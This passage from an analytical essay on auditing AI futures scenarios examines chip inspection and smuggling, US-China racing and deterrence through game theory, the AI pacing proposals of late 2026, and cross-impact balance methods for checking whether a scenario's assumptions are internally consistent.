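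Because inspections are limited to 20, the chance of finding a banned cluster depends heavily on intelligence. If a country has 200 equally suspicious buildings and one of them hides a cluster, inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If intelligence agencies can narrow the list to 40, the chance rises to 50 percent.

Inspectors would also have little time to stop a banned run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned size, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days. They are not sure governments could find a cluster of that size. A state that receives a complaint has five days to explain itself, and inspectors may then wait another 24 hours for access, so half the run could be over even without counting the Council's deliberations. One such run would not necessarily be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the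 limit below the level they consider dangerous. But a scenario in which inspectors arrive in time to stop a run assumes that someone noticed it almost immediately.

### Chips that go missing

Scher and colleagues cite American export controls on AI chips as a precedent for tracking the chips, but the precedent is stronger for some steps than for others. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, it was dealing with a well-known company that had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the government. A chip smuggler may be a small reseller that officials have never heard of, in a country where those officials need permission to investigate. Scher and colleagues say governments should start working now to understand smuggling routes, which suggests that they don't regard the problem as solved.

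An auditor can check a claim about the effectiveness of chip controls in much the same way as a claim about inspectors. Suppose an export agency has 20 officers abroad, each able to visit 50 buyers a year, and there are 10,000 buyers. A dishonest buyer then has a 10 percent chance of a visit each year. The chance of punishment is lower still, because a buyer who is visited may not have moved the chips yet or may have a convincing explanation for where they went.

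Scher and colleagues also point out that the danger depends on the number of chips outside the system, however small a share of the total they are. Scenarios often leave this out. If governments track 99 percent of ten million chips, the missing 100,000 are still enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 each. A scenario should therefore state how many missing chips would be tolerable, as well as the percentage that governments control.

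### States that refuse

Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once their leaders understand the danger. A leader who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone sees no gain in cheating, so even a weak penalty would be enough. The draft needs its harsh penalties for leaders who believe, for instance, that their own scientists can control superintelligence. How harsh the penalties need to be therefore depends on what one assumes leaders believe.

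The draft lets a member leave with 12 months' notice, but only after it gives up or destroys its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues admit this would be hard to ensure. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept testing despite the sanctions that followed.

They also list cases in which states used force. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with a computer worm in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that governments will sometimes attack a weapons programme, but neither Iran nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The same article of the draft would cover an attack on a data centre in a small country or in China. Iran is not a precedent for a scenario in which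 the coalition bombs a Chinese data centre and China doesn't retaliate.

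## Coordination: whether rivals are assumed to cooperate or race

Coordination means that several actors adjust their actions to one another's to reach an outcome none can reach alone. In some scenarios it fails, and companies or countries race to build superintelligence because each expects the others to. In others, rivals sign a treaty and keep it. Both the treaty and the idea that a race is unavoidable depend on assumptions, but readers usually ask how the treaty came about and accept the race as natural.

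*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out what must be true for the United States to have a reason to race China to superintelligence. The first country to build it must gain a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden jump in capability and some way of defeating a rival's nuclear deterrent. Both governments must know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. If capabilities grew gradually, the country behind could keep up, and if the Chinese government hadn't noticed what was at stake, the US would have no rival in the race. A scenario that explains the race only with "neither side could afford to stop" leaves the reader to fill in these conditions.

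### Two games

Game theorists describe such choices with payoff tables. In the two tables below, each country either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is the US payoff, and the second is China's. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

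| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in what a country gets by racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 12, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 10 each by holding back. In the stag hunt, a country that races alone gets only 2, so each does best by doing what the other does. There are then two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Katzke and Futerman, who use the payoffs in the second table, call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

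An author who values racing alone at 12 has already assumed a race. If the value is 2, a treaty is possible, and the plot can depend on whether the two governments trust each other. Hardly any scenario gives a payoff table, so an auditor has to infer from the text what each government thinks it would gain by racing while the other holds back.

The payoff from racing alone depends heavily on beliefs about safety. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone gets 20 if it can control the system and 0 if it can't. With a 60 percent chance of control, racing alone is worth 12, and with a 10 percent chance it is worth 2. If the other payoffs stay the same, the game changes from one type to the other at 50 percent.

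The two governments may also disagree. If American leaders accept the 60 percent estimate and Chinese leaders the 10 percent, the US races whatever China does. China would rather have held back, but it races too, because 1 is better than 0. In this example, a treaty is possible only if both governments are pessimistic about control.

Even in a stag hunt, cooperation requires some trust. With the payoffs above, the US does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that China will do the same is above 11 percent. If the payoffs were 9 for racing alone and 5 for each country when both race, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the US would need to be more than 83 percent confident that China will hold back. In the six-sentence story, two other countries copy the ban within about two months, so its author assumes that the countries are in a stag hunt and already trust one another a good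 deal.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that races despite knowing the danger. The US sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it goes ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one from 20 percent to below 10, which is a demanding standard for inspectors. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful if the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public, since the same data centres could do both kinds of work.

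Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma. If each country stops cooperating for good once the other has raced, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least 18 percent. But there is no next round once a country wins a decisive advantage. An author who cites decades of arms control as a precedent therefore assumes that no country can win the race to superintelligence outright.

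### Promises that expire

Two governments may both want a slowdown and still fail to agree on one. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state can't convincingly promise not to use power that it will have later. The political scientist James Fearon gave this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) as one answer to why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both sides better off.

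In a simple example, two countries compete for benefits from AI worth 100 in total. If they race now, the leader gets 65 and the follower 35, but each loses 10 by racing, which leaves them with 55 and 25. A slowdown would avoid both losses, so the follower could promise to leave the leader 55 and keep 45 for itself. The leader would then do as well as in the race, and the follower would gain 20. If the follower promised the leader 56 instead, both would gain.

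The follower, however, catches up during the slowdown. If the two raced then, each would get 50 less 10, or 40. The follower can therefore take 10 more than it promised, leaving the leader with 45, and the leader will accept this because racing would bring only 40. A leader who foresees this expects about 50 from a slowdown if the two bargain as equals, and 40 if the follower takes all it can. Both are less than the 55 it would get by racing now, so it races, and the two countries together lose 20.

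Making the race more dangerous may not persuade the leader to slow down. If the leader expects an even split after the slowdown, it will slow down once the harm from racing exceeds 15, because 65 minus 15 is 50. But if it expects the follower to take everything it can, it compares 65 minus the harm from racing with 50 minus the same harm. It then races unless the harm exceeds 65, because racing would then be worse than getting nothing. A scenario in which a frightening accident leads rivals to negotiate therefore also assumes something about how they will treat each other afterwards.

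The most direct fix is to stop the follower from fully catching up. If inspectors could hold both countries at their present positions, a later race would still give the leader 55, so it would lose nothing by waiting. Even if the follower caught up a little, the leader would do at least as well by waiting as by racing now, provided the two later shared the savings evenly and the leader's share in a race, now 65, fell no lower than 55.

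The follower could also offer a guarantee. It gains at most 15 by breaking its promise, the difference between the 55 it promised and the 40 the leader would accept. It would lose more than it gained by cheating if it first gave a third party chips or money worth more than 15, to be passed to the leader after a breach. Both countries would have to trust that third party, and few candidates come to mind for the US and China. A public promise is easier to arrange, but Katzke and Futerman call it a relatively weak device, since a government that breaks it mainly loses credibility.

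O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* surveys other legal tools for agreements that must survive large changes, including options, deliberately imprecise standards, renegotiation and binding decisions by a third party. Negotiators can't list every situation that advanced AI might create, so O'Keefe suggests that they agree in advance to be bound by some later decisions and set standards for making those decisions. A treaty could, for example, let a panel lower the limit on training runs as algorithms improve.

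These tools work best where a court can enforce them, as between two companies in the same country. A great power can ignore a panel's ruling for the same reasons it can break its original promise. Treaty law also has a doctrine that can release a state from its obligations when circumstances change dramatically, and a follower that has caught up with the leader might try to invoke it.

### Who has to accept a deal

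The examples so far treat each country as a single decision maker, as do scenarios in which "China decides" or "the US agrees". This is the unitary actor assumption. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) instead describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the people at home whose consent they need. Putnam calls the set of deals that would get this consent a win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

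Suppose the American and Chinese presidents would both be happy with 10 inspections a year of each other's data centres. The US Senate will accept only 12 or more, because it doesn't trust China, and Chinese security officials will accept at most 8. Although the presidents agree, no number is acceptable to both the Senate and the Chinese officials.

In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down three years later. A deal can also depend on parties that don't vote on it. It may fail because a court blocks the order that carries it out, because companies move their training abroad, or because an ally that makes chip equipment keeps selling it.

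Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could have kept, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver what it promised. Better inspections may deter a government from cheating, but they won't help one that can't deliver because it lost a vote. Weak support at home can also be useful in negotiations. A president who can say that the Senate would reject anything less may get better terms, though if both sides try this, they may get no deal.

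The words "the US" can cover institutions that disagree, as one week in November 2026 shows. On Monday, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. On Thursday, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement on military AI the next day and played down differences he had voiced between his department and Commerce over chips. Bessent said that officials were all following the president's instructions. If so, treating the administration as one actor does little harm, but the president can't instruct Congress, the courts or allied governments.

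Outsiders can see much less of the arguments inside the Chinese government, so it is tempting to treat China as a single actor. The auditor can at least ask which Chinese ministries, military bodies and companies would lose something under the deal, and how they respond in the scenario.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way for rivals to hold back without trusting one another. If a state sees a rival bidding for AI dominance, it sabotages the rival's project. It might start by covertly interfering with training, go on to cyberattacks, and in the extreme bomb data centres. Because every state expects this, none bids for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already describes the leading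 AI powers' situation. To keep it stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities.

The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone in the first table. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, a one-in-six chance of successful sabotage reduces that payoff from 12 to 10, and any higher chance turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Sabotage succeeds only if the rival notices the project in time, is willing to attack it and is able to disable it. If the chances of these are 60, 50 and 50 percent, each given the ones before, sabotage has a 15 percent chance of succeeding, which is slightly too low to turn the game into a stag hunt.

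Deterring a government from pursuing a larger prize requires a much more reliable threat. A government that values lasting dominance at 100 would be deterred only by a chance of sabotage above 90 percent. This is a problem for the deterrence strategy, because the belief that superintelligence brings dominance would make a rival willing to risk an attack, but it also makes the government harder to deter.

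Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines whether states could see a rival's progress well enough. A government might miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which needs no new building, or attack a project nowhere near superintelligence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, against a project that may look like ordinary commercial research.

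Katzke and Futerman had started from similar premises a few months earlier and expected war. They think a trailing state might attack because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that it can keep the conflict limited. It might also steal the leader's model to catch up cheaply, or leave the project alone because it expects to win the race itself. For MAIM to prevent war, the leading state has to back down when threatened, and the trailing state has to prefer sabotage to theft.

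*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics, mainly argues that an imperfect deterrent is better than the alternatives. That may well be true, and it is a reasonable argument for a policy. It doesn't support a predictive scenario in which deterrence holds for ten years, because that scenario depends on the threat working. The attacks on Iran and Iraq are as weak a precedent for that as they are for bombing a Chinese data centre.

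### The pacing proposals of late 2026

Companies and governments took several steps towards slowing or limiting AI in the last months of 2026. Such steps can be unilateral acts, offers or agreements. A unilateral act is one that a party takes without waiting for anyone else. An offer has no effect on other parties until they accept it, when it becomes an agreement. News reports easily blur these differences, and so do scenarios that start from the news.

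| Step | Kind | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Unilateral act | Rivals that also delay |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits on AI's capabilities | Offer | Companies that accept, and a measure they trust |
| Anthropic publishes its figures on OpenAI's suggested measure and offers to work together | Unilateral act and offer | An agreed measure |
| The UK proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Offer | Other governments' signatures |
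| Six AI companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary agreement | Legal force |
| The US and China set up a channel for AI incidents | Agreement | Any limit on development |
| The US and China agree to keep humans involved in military AI decisions | Agreement, as an American official described it | An explanation of how it will work |

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic put it off by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The passage describes the delay as substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

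Delaying an Anthropic training run by six weeks probably delays dangerous capabilities by much less, because the company's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate as two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A scenario that assumes a six-week training delay gives safety researchers six more weeks could therefore overstate the gain by a factor of 14 or more.

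Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's measures "voluntary and unilateral" but hopes that they will spread. He writes that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This is one executive's impression, and a practice that delays training by six weeks is harder to copy than most. A competitor delaying its own training in response would be a good signpost that the measures are spreading.

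Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about 3.5 to 5 months. If only American companies followed it, a lead over China of 6 to 12 months would shrink to between 1 and 8.5 months. The rule would therefore help the follower catch up, as in Fearon's problem, unless China slowed down too.

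Amodei regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China like the one in *AI 2040*. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and return to cautious development only if China seemed determined to race. His plan makes most sense if the Chinese government sees a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. Amodei also supports coordination with China on safety, but he would keep export controls on chips in the meantime, which would protect the American lead if the talks failed.

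OpenAI's proposal appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

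Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Gaming is the most serious of these problems for a shared limit, because if a company can make a strong model look weak, its rivals can't tell whether it is holding back. Even companies that would all prefer restraint may then end up racing.

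Also on 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The US is a G20 member, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen 11 days earlier, Trump had spoken against global regulation of AI. At the same meeting, Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety. An author who makes China the reluctant party in 2027 should explain what changed, or why Xi's call was not sincere.

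Companies and governments had also reached a few agreements by then. The September accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In the same month, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both governments confirmed this in writing, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from each.

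The agreement on military AI is harder to assess. Bessent said that no major military operation should start without a human involved, but Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, so a government could keep to it fully while racing to superintelligence.

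A scenario that opens in January 2027 can therefore take the agreement to set up an incident channel as given. If its two governments are limiting each other's training runs by that summer, the author has to explain why each came to trust the other and, if the deal is a treaty, how it got the votes in the Senate.

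## Internal consistency: whether the assumptions can hold together

A scenario is internally consistent if all its assumptions can be true together, given how each affects the others. An author could explain both the trust and the Senate votes in ways that are reasonable separately but conflict with each other. For example, the governments might trust each other because inspectors visit every large data centre each month, while the Senate approves the treaty because it allows only a few inspections a year.

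Conflicts like this arise easily when different experts supply different parts of a scenario. Song, Zhang and Lu warn in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency* that energy modellers often combine technological, policy, institutional and social assumptions without checking whether they fit together. The numbers can then be coherent while the assumptions contradict one another. Writing a scenario out as a detailed story exposes some problems. The AI Futures Project, for example, found a gap in verification while writing *AI 2040*. But a conflict between two distant chapters is still easy to miss.

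### Three kinds of conflict

Two assumptions contradict each other logically if the meaning of the words, or simple arithmetic, means they can't both be true. The monthly and occasional inspections are one example, and a regulator that inspects 40 data centres a month with enough staff for ten is another. Evidence can't resolve such a contradiction, so the author has to change one of the assumptions. But the auditor should first check that both assumptions apply to the same date, because a country can have a weak regulator in 2027 and a strong one in 2030.

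An empirical conflict is weaker. It means that nobody has seen the two things together, for example a nuclear-armed state that lets foreign inspectors enter any building in the country at an hour's notice. How much this matters depends on how many comparable cases there are. If 20 similar states have never done something, the chance for each could still be 14 percent, since at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance that none of the 20 would have done it. New technology can also make the record out of date. Until 1960, for example, no state could photograph a rival's missile sites from orbit.

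A causal conflict exists if one condition tends to undermine the other. Strict enforcement and a race between AI developers can coexist for a month, perhaps a year. But enforcement gives developers a reason to slow down, and racing gives them reasons to lobby against enforcement and hire the regulator's best engineers. A scenario can include both conditions, but it should explain what sustains them despite these pressures.

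A pair of assumptions can pass one consistency test and fail another. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats consistency as dependent on the criterion applied. Some methods test whether two developments can coexist, and others test how each influences the other. The assumptions that enforcement is strict and that developers are racing pass the first kind of test but may fail the second, so an auditor who calls a scenario inconsistent should say which test it fails. A combination isn't inconsistent just because the auditor finds it unacceptable, as they might with a military government that runs an effective safety regime.

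### Checking pairs

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s to list every form that something, such as a jet engine, could take. The analyst lists the conditions that matter and the possible states of each. Every combination of one state per condition is a candidate. Tom Ritchey later adapted the method to policy problems. In his version, analysts compare the states two at a time, and a computer removes every combination that contains a pair they have rejected.

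Checking assumptions in pairs takes much less work than checking every full combination. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which checked coherence by judgement, has six uncertainties with five possible scores each. That makes 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of scores, and rejecting a single pair rules out 625 combinations.

For *Sociotechnical imaginaries of a secure future*, researchers individually rated pairs of developments from 1 (total inconsistency) to 5 (strong mutual support), then settled their differences by consensus. They considered fast innovation very consistent with greater reliance on technology by the police, and thought it unlikely that security authorities would adopt new technologies while innovation was slow. The second judgement rests on an assumption about how soon authorities adopt inventions. They often buy equipment years after it is invented, so they could modernise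 a great deal during a decade of slow innovation. Readers can't detect this assumption from a rating of 1 or 2 unless the analysts also record their reason.

A set of assumptions can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. Suppose a regulator has 100 engineers and must test models, inspect data centres and investigate incidents, each of which takes 50 engineers. An analyst who compares the tasks in pairs finds no conflict, because the regulator can do any two, but it can't do all three. An analyst can also wrongly reject a pair that a third assumption would make consistent. A growing regulator may seem incompatible with racing developers who outbid it for staff, but the two can coexist if, for example, a very large public budget lets the regulator match the companies' pay.

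### Cross-impact balance

*Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, contrasts Ritchey's pairwise reduction with cross-impact balance, in which the analyst evaluates every combination as a whole. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance in 2001. Older cross-impact methods required experts to estimate conditional and joint probabilities. According to *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis*, this is very hard because the experts must foresee the combined effect of the whole network of influences. In cross-impact balance, they judge only the direct influence of one condition on another, and the combined effect is calculated from those judgments.

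Weimer-Jehle (2009) sets out the procedure in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*. The analyst chooses the conditions and gives each one a few mutually exclusive states. Experts then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other conditions, usually from −3 to +3, with zero meaning no direct influence. *Exploring “big picture” scenarios for resilience in social–ecological systems* defines scores of 1, 2 and 3, in either direction, as weak, moderate and strong influences.

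To test a combination, the analyst takes the rows that belong to its states and adds up the scores in each column. The total for a state measures how strongly the rest of the combination supports it. The combination is consistent if, for every condition, the chosen state scores at least as high as each of its alternatives. In symbols, this must hold for every condition j and every state l of that condition:

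Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the chosen state of condition i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for that state's influence on state l of condition j.

In an invented example with three conditions, the government's capacity is weak or strong, enforcement is lax or strict, and AI developers race or hold back. In the table, the condition in each row influences the conditions in the columns.

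| | Weak | Strong | Lax | Strict | Race | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak capacity** | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Strong capacity** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Lax enforcement** | +1 | −1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| **Strict enforcement** | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Developers race** | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| **Developers hold back** | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | | |

Each score needs a reason. Racing developers weaken the government (−2 towards strong capacity) because they hire away its engineers, while developers that hold back have no effect on its capacity. Strict enforcement strengthens the government a little because government staff gain experience. The +1 score from strong capacity to holding back must represent something other than strict enforcement, or the analyst would count the same influence twice. It could reflect the government's ability to protect developers' models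 from theft, which makes slowing down less risky.

A scenario might combine strong capacity, strict enforcement and racing developers. Strong capacity scores −1 (+1 from strict enforcement and −2 from the race), while weak capacity scores +1. The combination fails because the chosen state scores lower than its alternative. Strict enforcement passes, with +2 from strong capacity and −1 from the race. Racing fails by more, because strong capacity and strict enforcement both count against it, for a score of −3, while holding back scores +3.

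The next table gives each chosen state's score in all eight combinations. Each condition has only two states, with opposite scores, so a negative number means the other state scores higher.

| Combination | Capacity | Enforcement | Developers | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, lax, race | +3 | +3 | +3 | Yes |
| Weak, lax, hold back | +1 | +1 | −3 | No |
| Weak, strict, race | +1 | −3 | −1 | No |
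| Weak, strict, hold back | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Strong, lax, race | −3 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Strong, lax, hold back | −1 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Strong, strict, race | −1 | +1 | −3 | No |
| Strong, strict, hold back | +1 | +3 | +3 | Yes |

Only two combinations of government strength, enforcement and developer behavior sustain themselves. In one, a weak government enforces rules laxly and developers race, and in the other, a strong government enforces them strictly and developers hold back. A scenario that ends in any other combination needs an outside force to keep it there, and the table shows where to look for that force.

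The weak world is more stable than the strong one. Weimer-Jehle measures the consistency of a combination by the smallest gap between the score of a chosen state and that of its best alternative. The gap is 6 in the weak world (+3 against −3 for every condition) but only 2 in the strong one, where little supports the government's capacity except the experience its staff gain from enforcement. An author whose scenario has a lasting strong regime should therefore explain most fully who funds it and who works there.

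The same arithmetic shows the problem with the 100 engineers. Suppose public demand gives each of the regulator's three tasks a score of +3, and each task the regulator performs lowers the scores of the other two by 2. If it performs two tasks, each of them scores 3 − 2 = +1 and continues, while the third scores 3 − 4 = −1 and stays undone. If it performs all three, each scores −1, so that combination is inconsistent.

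In Weimer-Jehle's own, larger example, five people influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while the rest disagree. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, so an analyst who looked only at that pair would have no reason to connect them.

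### When one score decides the result

So far we have assumed that a race weakens the government. Someone could reasonably believe instead that a race alarms politicians into building capacity. That would change the score for racing's effect on strong capacity from −2 to +2.

The weak world is then no longer consistent. Lax enforcement still pushes capacity towards weak by 1, but the race now pushes it towards strong by 2, so strong capacity scores +1 and weak capacity −1. The strong, strict world still passes because nobody is racing in it. The other six combinations still fail, so changing one judgement has reduced the number of consistent futures from two to one.

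Any scenario that ends in the weak world depends on that judgement. The auditor can also work out how much the judgement can change before the ending becomes inconsistent. The weak world stays consistent as long as the score from racing to strong capacity is no higher than +1, where the two capacity states tie. Two experts who disagree about whether the score is −2 or 0 therefore don't need to resolve it, but an expert who would give it +2 disagrees with the author about the ending.

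The evidence for this score is mixed. The American withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that alarm can change what officials want within days. But the matrix condition is capacity, and the invented regulator that hired ten inspectors a month took until December to reach full strength. Alarm might build capacity over several years but do very little in the first six months. If the government in a scenario stays weak throughout a long race, the author should explain why alarm didn't build its capacity, perhaps because companies hired people faster than the government could.

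An auditor can repeat this test for every score. In the weak world, reversing any one score of 2 overturns the result, but reversing any one score of 1 does not. A small score can still be decisive, as the +1 from strict enforcement to strong capacity is in the strong world. If strict enforcement exhausted the regulator's staff and that score were −1, strong capacity would score −1 and the strong world would fail as well.

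### A test of the IPCC's emissions scenarios

Researchers have used the method to audit scenarios that governments relied on. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, contained four storylines about the twenty-first century. Six modelling teams turned them into 40 scenarios, which the report treated as equally valid and assigned no probabilities. According to the IPCC's *A Roadmap to the SRES Scenarios*, the storylines also served to keep the scenarios consistent. For example, the roadmap describes combining rapid technological change with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes as "rather inconsistent". That judgement is sensible, but it covers only one group of conditions, not a whole storyline.

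Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the four storylines with cross-impact balance and found that they varied widely in internal consistency. They also generated and ranked a very large number of other combinations, and found that the 40 scenarios underrepresented futures in which economies develop with very high carbon emissions.

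Vanessa Schweizer had begun this work in her doctoral research. In her *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, she describes some of the IPCC's scenarios as self-reinforcing and others as unstable or transitional, and concludes that they were not equally plausible accounts of long-term trends. Some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed anything in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent, and they stayed highly consistent when she changed the underlying judgements.

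In contrast, the lowest-emission scenarios, known as A1T, became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system. Their plausibility therefore depended partly on a judgement about what governments could achieve. Schweizer recommended making energy and emissions policies explicit conditions in future scenarios, so that readers could see this dependence. The same advice applies to an AI scenario that goes well because of regulation the author hardly describes.

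The audit was useful because it found a gap in the set of scenarios as well as weak points in individual ones. A government that planned for the published range would have paid too little attention to some self-reinforcing, high-carbon futures. In 2010, Schweizer pointed out that actual emissions had been following the highest rates the IPCC considered. Clean technology has since improved faster than modellers expected, a reminder that even a perfectly consistent scenario may not happen.

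### Whether readers can follow the reasoning

Readers can check a scenario's consistency only if they can find out how its authors connected the parts. Kosow calls this traceability, and it covers which developments the authors considered, how they thought these influenced one another, how they assembled each scenario, and why they chose this set of scenarios over another.

Kosow studied two projects that combined cross-impact balance with computer models. One project supplied assumptions about Germany in 2030 for environmental models, and the other produced scenarios for Lima's water supply in 2040. She conducted 32 interviews and rated the results from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

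| | Germany 2030 | Lima's water 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developments the authors considered | 5 | 5 |
| How the developments influence one another | 2 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for method experts inside the project | 2 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for method experts inside the project |
| How the authors assembled each scenario | 3 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for method experts inside the project | 3 for outsiders and non-experts, 6 for method experts inside the project |
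| Why they chose this set | 3, for experts only | 1, for experts inside the project only |

People could easily see what the scenarios contained, but most could not see why the parts belonged together. Once the analysts had turned the matrix into stories and input data, the influences were hidden again. These are one researcher's ratings of two projects, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap between 2 and 6 is large enough to matter. It suggests that publishing a matrix without the reason for each score mainly helps people who already understand the method. *The best of both worlds?* (Kosow, 2016) treats understanding the method as a precondition for traceability, and traceability as a precondition for consistency.

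The projects did better on consistency. Every German scenario was internally consistent by the method's own rule, as were three of the four for Lima. The Lima team gave up consistency in the fourth to keep the support of the group that had helped write the scenarios. People who must use a scenario may have good reasons to want a future that the matrix excludes. The team's choice does no harm if readers know which scenario is inconsistent and what would have to sustain it.

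Kosow also distinguishes consistency within one scenario from three other kinds: consistency across a set of scenarios, between different forms of the same scenario, and between the models behind those forms. A set can be inconsistent even if each scenario in it is consistent. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, software security differs between Slow Burn and Open Frontier without explanation. Different forms of a scenario can also conflict, such as when the story describes mass unemployment but the spreadsheet behind it has income tax revenue rising.

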